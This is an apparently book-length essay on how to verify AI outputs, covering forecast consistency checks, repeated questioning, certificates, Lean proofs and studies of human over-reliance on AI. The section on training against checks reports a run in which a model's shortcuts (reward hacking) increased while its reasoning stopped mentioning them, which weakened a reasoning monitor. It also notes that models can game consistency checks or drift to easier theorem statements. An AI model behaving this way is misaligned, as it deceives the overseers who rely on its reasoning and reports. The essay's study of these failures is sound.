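Suppose a model gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, 34 per cent by the end of 2028 and 31 per cent by the end of 2029. Anything that has happened by the end of 2028 has also happened by the end of 2029, so the last figure cannot be lower than the one before it. The first differences are 14 and −3 percentage points, and the negative one shows the contradiction.

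- chance by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029: 20%, 34%, 31%
- chance of happening during 2028 and during 2029: 14%, −3%

A probability cannot be negative, so the check reveals an error without anyone knowing the future, but it does not show which figure is wrong. The 34 may be too high, the 31 too low, or all three figures wrong. In a table, the pattern of disturbed differences would have shown which entry was wrong and by how much.

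Suppose the real chances are 10, 17 and 20 per cent. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both later forecasts to 32.5 per cent. This moves the 2028 forecast slightly closer to the truth and the 2029 forecast slightly further from it. The sum of the squared errors falls by less than 3 per cent.

If the model had said 20, 34 and 40 per cent instead, every forecast would be twice the real chance, but the check would still pass because the differences, 14 and 6, are both positive. The model would also pass checks based on other rules of probability if its other answers were consistent with these forecasts. For example, it might give a 60 per cent chance that the event will not happen by the end of 2029, and a 17.5 per cent chance that it will happen in 2028 if it has not happened before. Forecasts that follow correctly from one mistaken view of the world obey every law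 of probability, just as a table built up by addition from a wrong starting value passes differencing.

### How consistent are newer forecasters?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the tests to ten rules and measured violations of all ten by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's stated chances. They counted a failure when the contradiction was at least as bad as giving 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed in 18 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the rule and the question set.

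Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the same idea to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with questions about a stock's return on the next trading day. In one example, the stated chances were 40.00 per cent for a small fall, 38.33 per cent for a small rise and 81.67 per cent for either. The first two add up to 78.33 per cent. If each bet paid £1, a gambler could buy the two separate bets for 78.33 pence, sell the combined bet for 81.67 pence, and keep 3.3 pence whatever the stock did.

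The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 pence to 20 pence per pound staked, depending on the model. Accuracy varied far less. The worst model's Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, was only about 10 per cent higher than the best one's. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The two rankings were nevertheless very similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, though the strength of the link varied by rule. The correlation for the rule on conditional probabilities was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another, while for the rule on opposites it was 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets.

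Consistency therefore helps somewhat in choosing between models. It is a weaker guide to whether a single forecast is accurate, partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, without one quality causing the other.

The result also depends on whether related questions are asked together or separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put related questions to three models. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the failures fell to one scenario in 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found that putting all fourteen of their questions in one request almost eliminated the contradictions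 of GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely.

When a model answers a question twice in one conversation, it produces the second answer from text that includes the first. It can therefore make the two agree even if the first is wrong, much as two of Maskelyne's human computers made their tables agree by copying. A user who compares answers to find errors should ask for them in separate conversations.

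### Does removing the contradictions improve the answers?

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,587 questions with known outcomes. They had GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, forecast each event along with several related ones, then tried different ways of reconciling the forecasts. In the table, negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in failures to add up to 100% |
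|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile them, with no special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them, using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

Two of the methods removed every contradiction. One improved the forecasts slightly, as in the example of the three dates, and the other made them worse. Averaging ten runs left more than half the contradictions in place but produced more accurate forecasts than either. The method that helped most used the reasons behind the forecasts as well as the numbers. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. A contradiction shows that the forecasts need another look, but correcting them requires evidence about the question.

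### Rewording, reversing, totals and units

Most people are not making sets of forecasts, but the same approach gives them several simple checks.

Rewording a question should not change the answer. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often it does, using 16 open models and eight tests of factual knowledge. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) On Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they changed only the order of the options. In five of the six model families, the largest model changed its answer to at least half of the questions, and Llama 2 13B Chat changed 60.5 per cent of its answers. Its accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, about 35 per cent, but changed only 31 per cent of its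 answers, a difference that a test reporting accuracy alone would have missed.

These models date from 2021 to 2024, and newer ones are much more accurate, so the rates should not be applied to current systems. But the sensitivity has not disappeared. When Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to some of their requests to GPT-OSS-120B, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, most of the remarks made its forecasts significantly less consistent.

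Reversing the question is a stricter test. For a yes-or-no forecast, the user also asks for the chance that the event will not happen and checks that the two figures add up to 100 per cent. In Yuan and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1's totals were off by about 22 percentage points, measured as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses.

For a factual answer, the user can turn each fact into a question. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) automates this. If a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, the program asks the model in which years Argentina won it. If the model now answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, the program flags the dates. The method scored between 0.66 and 0.86 on four tests with two small models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Flagging answers at random would score about the share of answers that are wrong, so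 0.86 is less impressive on a test where most answers are wrong.

A total in an answer is easy to check. If a model lists costs of £4,200, £1,850 and £975 and gives the total as £7,205, adding them up gives £7,025. But this check won't catch a cost that the model left out of both the list and the total. Models do poorly when they have to produce the parts of a total one at a time. When GPT-5.1 separately forecast the probability of each outcome in a complete set of three or more, the sum missed 100 per cent by about 47 points on the same measure.

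Checking units can expose a wrong formula, but only if the mistake changes the units of the result. The time a pendulum takes to swing there and back is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, in metres per second squared. The metres cancel and leave seconds. If a model turns the fraction upside down, the result comes out in "per second", which cannot be a length of time. If it leaves out the 2π, the answer is still in seconds, but for a one-metre pendulum it is 0.32 instead of 2.0.

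### Asking the same question again

Many programs for detecting false answers run the same question through a model several times and measure how much the answers vary. The reasoning is that guessed answers will differ each time.

*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how well one such program, SelfCheckGPT, sorted an open model's right answers from its wrong ones. It classified 82 per cent of the answers correctly on a set of trivia questions, 73 per cent on a set of general factual questions, and 64 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Asking the model whether its own answer was right did worse on the first two sets, at 71 and 59 per cent, and about as well on MMLU, at 65 per cent. These rates include right answers that the program passed, so if the model were right on more than 64 per cent of the exam questions, passing every answer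 would have scored higher than SelfCheckGPT.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a model always gets 860 right and always gives the same wrong answer to 60. On the other 80 it guesses, giving either the right answer or one particular wrong answer with equal probability. If asked each question once, it gets about 100 wrong, or 10 per cent. A user who asks each question four times and accepts only unanimous answers will accept about 10 of the 80 guesses. Of the 930 accepted answers, about 65 are wrong, or 7 per cent. Asking each question a hundred times would reduce this only to 6.5 per cent, because the 60 repeated errors would still be unanimous.

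If only 10 of the 100 errors were the repeated kind and the other 90 came from guessing, asking four times would leave about 2.5 per cent of the accepted answers wrong. So how useful the check is depends on the mix of errors, which the user of a single model usually does not know.

A model's answers may also vary little from one run to the next. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times and got the same answer every time for 95 per cent of the questions, although its forecasts for related events contradicted one another. Fluri and colleagues found that chance variation explained less than a fifth of the large contradictions between answers to reworded questions. Rewording a question therefore tends to reveal more inconsistency than repeating it.

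### The same wrong answer every time

Ganesh and colleagues describe a question about a pregnant woman with symptoms of Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs when the researchers shuffled the options, so a user who asked twice would have had some warning. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline every time, so asking again would have made the wrong answer look more reliable. Tetracycline carries known risks in pregnancy, and the suitable drug on the list was amoxicillin.

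The proportion of such persistent errors differed sharply between subjects. On Med-HALT, many errors appeared or disappeared when the order of the options changed. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, most errors stayed the same however the researchers arranged the prompt. A model that has learned from text full of a common myth will tend to repeat the myth however often it is asked. Different models may have learned the same myth, which is one reason agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

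Ganesh and colleagues then tested four methods of detecting hallucinations, all based on some measure of a model's uncertainty. They compared each method's average scores for right and wrong answers across the 16 models, and then for answers that stayed the same and those that changed. They concluded that the methods detect consistency, not correctness.

The results support a slightly milder conclusion, that the methods can find wrong answers where these are mostly guesses but fail where the model is consistently mistaken. Across three tests and four methods, the scores differed significantly between stable and changing answers in eleven of twelve comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in six of twelve. Three of the four methods distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent on Med-HALT and on a test drawn from Wikipedia, but none did on TruthfulQA. Ganesh and colleagues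 left out the most recent detection methods, but *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), reports the same weakness in methods based on uncertainty, which often fail when a model is confident of a wrong answer.

A question that draws on a different fact has a better chance of exposing such an error. After the model chooses tetracycline, a user could ask it in a new conversation which antibiotics doctors avoid in pregnancy. Van Roomen's identity exposed errors in the *Opus Palatinum* in a similar way, by linking entries calculated from different sines. If the model has both facts wrong in the same way, this check will miss the error too.

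### Most answers have no neighbours

Differencing can check every entry in a table of logarithms because the table has the same structure throughout. Most questions do not come in a series like this. The capital of Australia cannot be inferred from the capital of Austria, for example, so a list of capitals would be as hard to difference as a factor table.

Even when a model's answers are related, the relation usually constrains each answer much less than neighbouring entries constrain a number in a mathematical table. In a seven-place table, the neighbouring entries were enough to correct the last figure of the logarithm of 57,629. If a model gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2027 and a 31 per cent chance by 2029, any forecast from 20 to 31 per cent for 2028 is consistent with them, so this check would miss most wrong forecasts.

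Table-makers knew the order of their numbers, but with AI outputs someone has to find the relations and can get them wrong. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write related questions, then asked a language model to confirm that they were related. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests forecasters on live events, has a language model look for outcomes that imply others, such as a bitcoin price above $220,000, which implies one above $200,000. If the model misreads a question, the check can flag a contradiction that does not exist or miss one that does. Ganesh and colleagues had a program reword the questions in their Wikipedia test and did not confirm that the meaning stayed the same, so some of the changed answers may be correct answers to a changed question.

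### A model can learn to pass the check

Developers can train a model on the results of a check, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including ways of passing that leave the fault in place. Proof-reading a printed table does not make the errors caused by loose type harder to find in this way.

The simplest example is a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question. As Paleka and colleagues note, it perfectly satisfies the rules on opposites and on rewording but is useless. A program they built to remove contradictions of a chosen kind from a model's forecasts reduced those contradictions, but it did not reliably reduce other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate. Fluri and colleagues found something similar when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Its failures on opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its failures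 on rewording rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a more worrying case. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and their written reasoning often mentions the shortcut openly. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent at the end.

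Shortcuts probably increased by about a quarter during the run, although judging by the model's reasoning they had fallen by more than half. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have caught about 89 per cent of all shortcuts at the start of training and 64 per cent at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The exact figures come from one small run and may not apply to others. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

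That check involved reading a model's reasoning rather than comparing its answers, but training can weaken a consistency check in the same way. If training penalizes a model for contradicting itself, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by working out the right answer or by always giving the same wrong one.

The result depends on whether the training also rewards being right. Yuan and colleagues trained their reconciling model on the real outcomes of past events as well as on consistency, and it was more consistent and more accurate on later events. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training on outcomes reduced contradictions on Paleka and colleagues' tests. But we have no real outcomes for a forecast about 2040 or a disputed legal judgment, and these are the cases where people most need a check that doesn't depend on them. For these cases, Paleka and colleagues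 suggest drawing rules at random during training, or having a second system look for the rules that the model is most likely to break.

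## When can an answer be verified without recomputing it?

Consistency checks compare a model's answers with one another, so a model that is consistently wrong will pass them. For some questions, a reader can instead check the answer against the question itself, with far less work than finding it took. For example, a reader can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, and the work saved grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number published as a challenge, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

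A reader can also check a solution to a cubic equation without knowing how to solve cubics. Suppose a model gives 2.095 as a solution of x³ − 2x − 5 = 0, to three decimals. The left-hand side is −0.0006 at 2.0945 and +0.0106 at 2.0955. Because it changes smoothly, it must be zero somewhere in between, and that solution rounds to 2.095.

Sometimes a proposed solution is easy to check, but a claim that no solution exists is not. Suppose an accountant receives £10,000 and wants to know which of 20 unpaid invoices it covers. There are more than a million possible selections. If a model lists seven invoices, the accountant can add them up to see whether they come to £10,000, though the customer may have meant a different set with the same total. If the model replies that no selection works, no single sum can confirm it. Users of factor tables had the same problem with numbers listed as prime,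 because there was no factor to check.

### Freivalds' test

The checksum used to detect chip errors in matrix multiplication compares column totals, so it misses errors that cancel. If the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), a chip could return 20 and 42 in the first column and the total would still be 62. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that uses random numbers, so any given error has a chance of being caught.

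Suppose a model multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and gives 51 instead of 50 for the bottom-right entry. The reader can check the product by tossing a coin for each column to get a vector r of zeros and ones. The reader then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with the claimed product times r. A correct product always matches, because A(Br) equals (AB)r.

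| Vector r | B times r | A times that | Claimed product times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |

Two of the four vectors expose the error. In larger matrices, with any number of wrong entries, at least half of the vectors do. This is because changing the coin for a wrong entry's column from 0 to 1, with all the other coins fixed, changes the mismatch in that entry's row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero both times.

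The chance that a wrong product passes k trials, each with a new random vector, is therefore at most 2^−k, which is about one in a thousand for ten trials and one in a million for twenty. Multiplying two matrices with a thousand rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Each trial takes about three million, so twenty trials take about 6 per cent as many. If the reader draws the numbers in r from 0 to 999,999 instead of tossing coins, the chance is at most one in a million after a single trial, because at most one value in each position can hide the error.

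With most checks, the fraction of errors caught, d, is hard to estimate because it varies with the kind of error. With this one, d is at least 0.999999 after twenty trials for every kind of error, including forgotten carries, software bugs and deliberate fraud. Even if the source were wrong 99 times in 100, fewer than one in 10,000 of the products that passed would be wrong. Each repetition further reduces the chance of missing an error, because each trial depends on new coin tosses and not on how the error arose.

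The guarantee depends on the reader choosing r after seeing the product. A producer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column and still pass the test. The test also doesn't check whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

### Checkers and certificates

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker tests one answer at a time. It must almost always accept the answer if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject a wrong answer. They also required the checker to be substantially faster than any known way of solving the problem, partly because a checker that has no time to repeat the program's method is less likely to repeat its bugs. The Gerbicz check on long chains of squarings takes the same approach.

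Some answers can be verified even though they seem to offer nothing to check. Suppose a program reports that two network diagrams, G and H, are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the points would make them match. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, copies that diagram, shuffles the points, and asks the program whether the copy matches G. If the diagrams are different, a correct program gets this right every time. If they are the same network, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the program has only an even chance of being right in each round. A false claim would pass twenty rounds about once in a million times.

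Other algorithms make the reader's job easier by supplying a certificate along with the answer. Suppose a program says that 97 is the largest number that divides both 8,633 and 8,051. Two divisions show that it divides both, but not that nothing larger does. So the program also supplies the numbers 14 and 15, because

14 × 8,633 − 15 × 8,051 = 120,862 − 120,765 = 97.

Any number that divides both 8,633 and 8,051 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 97 and can't be larger.

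Vaughan Pratt proved in 1975 that even a prime can have a certificate. The number 3 certifies that 7 is prime, because the successive powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 after division by 7, which are all the possible remainders except zero. No number can do this for a composite, because powers that return to a remainder of 1 never leave a remainder that shares a factor with the composite. For a large prime, the certificate also lists the prime factors of the number just below it, so that a checker can test a few powers instead of all of them. A factor table with such certificates would have let readers confirm its primes, but it would have been much longer.

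### What Lean checks

A proof is also meant to work as a certificate, since following an argument is usually easier than finding one. But long proofs are hard to read closely. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that arises because no researcher can personally verify everything. Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them.

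To prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd, someone can define n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The proof must then supply a whole number m with n² = 2m + 1. Here m is 2k² + 2k, and the proof must show that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. If the author wrote 2k² + k by mistake, the two sides would not be equal and Lean would reject the proof. Each step must follow from the basic rules of Lean's logic or from theorems that Lean has already checked, many of them in a large shared library called Mathlib.

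The kernel, a fairly small part of Lean, does this final checking. It examines only the finished proof, so it makes no difference whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it, or how many failed attempts came first. A reader therefore need not trust the AI. The kernel would reject a sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three papers in October, because the step containing it would not follow.

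A Lean proof can contain gaps or cheats, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to look for them. An author can skip a step with the placeholder "sorry" or add a new axiom that assumes the hard part. One command lists every axiom that a proof relies on, and only three standard ones should appear. The manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. In its strictest procedure, the reader writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel again, and checks that it proves exactly the reader's statement.

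The reader then still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the isolation, and the wording of the statement. In July 2026 the kernel's developers fixed a fault that could have let a false proof through, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) promises investment in additional independently written checkers.

Checking can also require a powerful computer. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers of such a proof have to trust someone else's report that it passed, though anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the check.

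### The statement still needs a reader

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone has to read that statement and decide whether it means what the paper claims. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

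A mistake in the other direction, which makes the statement too easy to prove, is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number N there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone forgets to write "larger than N", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every N. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem, though true, would be no evidence for the conjecture. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a software company's review of an OpenAI release, notes that the checking process does not flag this kind of error.

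A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what it states either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a theorem called "TheRiemannHypothesis" may state something else, and that authors can even redefine the natural numbers. For some famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib has statements that its maintainers have checked, so a reader can insist on a proof of one of those.

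For other results, the statement can be very long because it depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Xena reports that stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, which the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully. The post says the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

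A proof of the theorem rules out some mistakes in its definitions, but not all. If the definition of one of the exceptional groups left out the real group, the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can drift from the intended statement towards one it is able to prove. It is much safer for the reader, or someone else with no stake in the result, to write the statement. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that mathematicians can now use Lean to verify their own papers with the help of a leading AI model. They know what their theorem is supposed to say, so they are well placed to catch a bad translation into Lean.

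### How much of OpenAI's collection Lean covered

When OpenAI published its 722 papers in October 2026, its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of the papers came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November, Xena put the share of papers with some Lean code at about 45 per cent.

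None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean keeps out such errors, because the three papers were withdrawn together and more than half of the collection had no Lean code. Leech and colleagues also counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, and they call such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

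A paper can have Lean code without having its main result verified. Xena counts 290 theorems in the collection with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. If each of the other 252 belonged to a different paper, about a third of the 722 papers would have code that at least stated their main result. One of the 38 is from a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The paper proves the conjecture with no restrictions, but the Lean code covers only its Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, so a reader could be misled only by assuming that Lean code meant the whole paper had been checked.

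A later release has the same gap, even though its formal proof settles the central question. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers, written by an unnamed internal model, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously stretched into the standard sphere can also be smoothly stretched into it. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof shows one exists. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the formal proof does not cover.

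The formal proof also takes a different route from the lead paper. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026), who helped to develop the theory behind the lead paper's argument, noted that this argument had no Lean proof yet, and joked, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The Lean proof shows that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't show whether the lead paper's argument is correct.

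OpenAI did not run Lean or comparator when it added these files to its collection, according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. But GeekRadar cites a public build in which Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the standard axioms and skips no steps. A navigator who wondered whether Maskelyne's comparers had done their job could not repeat the comparison.

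### Answers without a certificate

A certificate shows whether an answer follows from the information in the question. That is enough to check a multiplication or a theorem, but many questions depend on facts that neither the question nor the answer contains. Perfect certificates for the Northampton annuity prices would have shown that the prices followed from Price's death rates and the interest rate. They would not have shown whether those death rates were accurate, so the Treasury would still have lost money.

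A forecast has no certificate because nothing a model writes today can prove what will happen next year. A diagnosis depends on the state of the patient's body, so an argument alone cannot verify it, though a biopsy or a blood test may. A reader can check each sentence of a summary against the original, but would have to read the whole original to know whether the summary left out something important. For such answers, a reader can ask for extra output that makes part of the answer checkable.

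| Answer | What to ask for | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | the past cases and figures behind it | whether this case will turn out like those |
| Diagnosis | the findings that support it, and a test that could rule it out | conditions that nobody considered |
| Summary | a quotation and page number for each claim | what the summary omits |
| "There is no such clause in these contracts" | a list of the documents searched | whether the search missed one |

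Quotations are the most widely useful evidence for verifying an answer without redoing the work. Opening the source and finding the quoted passage catches invented sources and quotations, and an ordinary text search can find the passage without AI. Deciding whether the passage supports the claim takes judgement, because a real quotation may come from a paragraph that goes on to reject it. Checking twenty quotations at a minute each takes twenty minutes, while reading a 200-page document at two minutes a page takes nearly seven hours.

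Checking a quotation against its source shows only that the source contains those words. If a model quotes a faulty source accurately, its answer will pass this check, just as a wrong logarithm passed when Babbage's proof-readers compared it with faulty tables.

The last row of the table is the accountant's problem again, since a search that finds nothing gives the reader nothing to check. The reader can test such a search by planting known cases. Someone with 500 contracts could add the clause to copies of twenty of them, mix these in with the rest and run the search again. If the model finds only fourteen of the twenty, it is missing about 30 per cent of such clauses, and its report that the real contracts contain none is much less credible. If it finds all twenty, the report is much more credible, provided that the planted clauses are as hard to spot as real ones would be.

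## How should users and institutions decide how far to trust an output?

A user who knows how to open a source, reword a question or plant known cases still has to decide which answers are worth checking. Most people seem to check now and then. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question on checking said that they check AI output at least some of the time. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 regular chatbot users from the same month, in which 39 people said that they never verified answers and 14 said that they always did. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey in which 66 per cent of employees trusted AI output without checking it. All three results could be true of the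 same people, since someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say that they sometimes check and that they usually don't.

### Following wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

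When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference.

Feedback helped less when people were unsure of their own answer. In an experiment with 123 students, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 per cent of them to switch answers on the fifth question, where they had little confidence in their own. Guessing alone would have made about 40 per cent switch. These students had noticed the assistant's record, since they rated it as often wrong.

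An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to mislead, so these rates probably overstate the danger in everyday use. But everyday users often get no feedback either. Maskelyne learned how good his longitude was when the ship reached St Helena, while someone who asks a model to interpret a contract may never find out whether the interpretation was right.

People are also less willing to admit that they don't know something when they can get an answer from AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, chosen because the model nearly always got them wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per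 cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones made people consult the AI a little less and do slightly better, but they still did worse than people without it.

Training professionals to use AI critically does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received the suggestions unaltered scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.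 The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the faulty advice was worse than none.

### Do explanations, confidence labels and pauses help?

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people 15 answers to questions about articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, for example giving Alberta instead of Scotland. Some participants could open the whole article, some saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and some read only an AI-written explanation.

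| Supporting material | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 9% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% | 21% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was between 81 and 86 per cent in every group, and the differences could be due to chance. But people who relied on an explanation missed more than half of the errors. Irons and colleagues had told them that "a different AI" would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify it. The participants therefore thought they had an independent check when they mostly had an argument for the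 answer.

Explanations worked better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Those who read the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses produced smaller gains, which could be due to chance. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw ranked lists gave the model's top diagnosis 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for those who saw the other two formats.

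One likely reason for the contrast is that the radiologists could check the reasoning against the scan, whereas the readers of AI explanations in the other experiment could not see the article. Part of the gain may also come from better advice, because the model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning gave no clear advantage on the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

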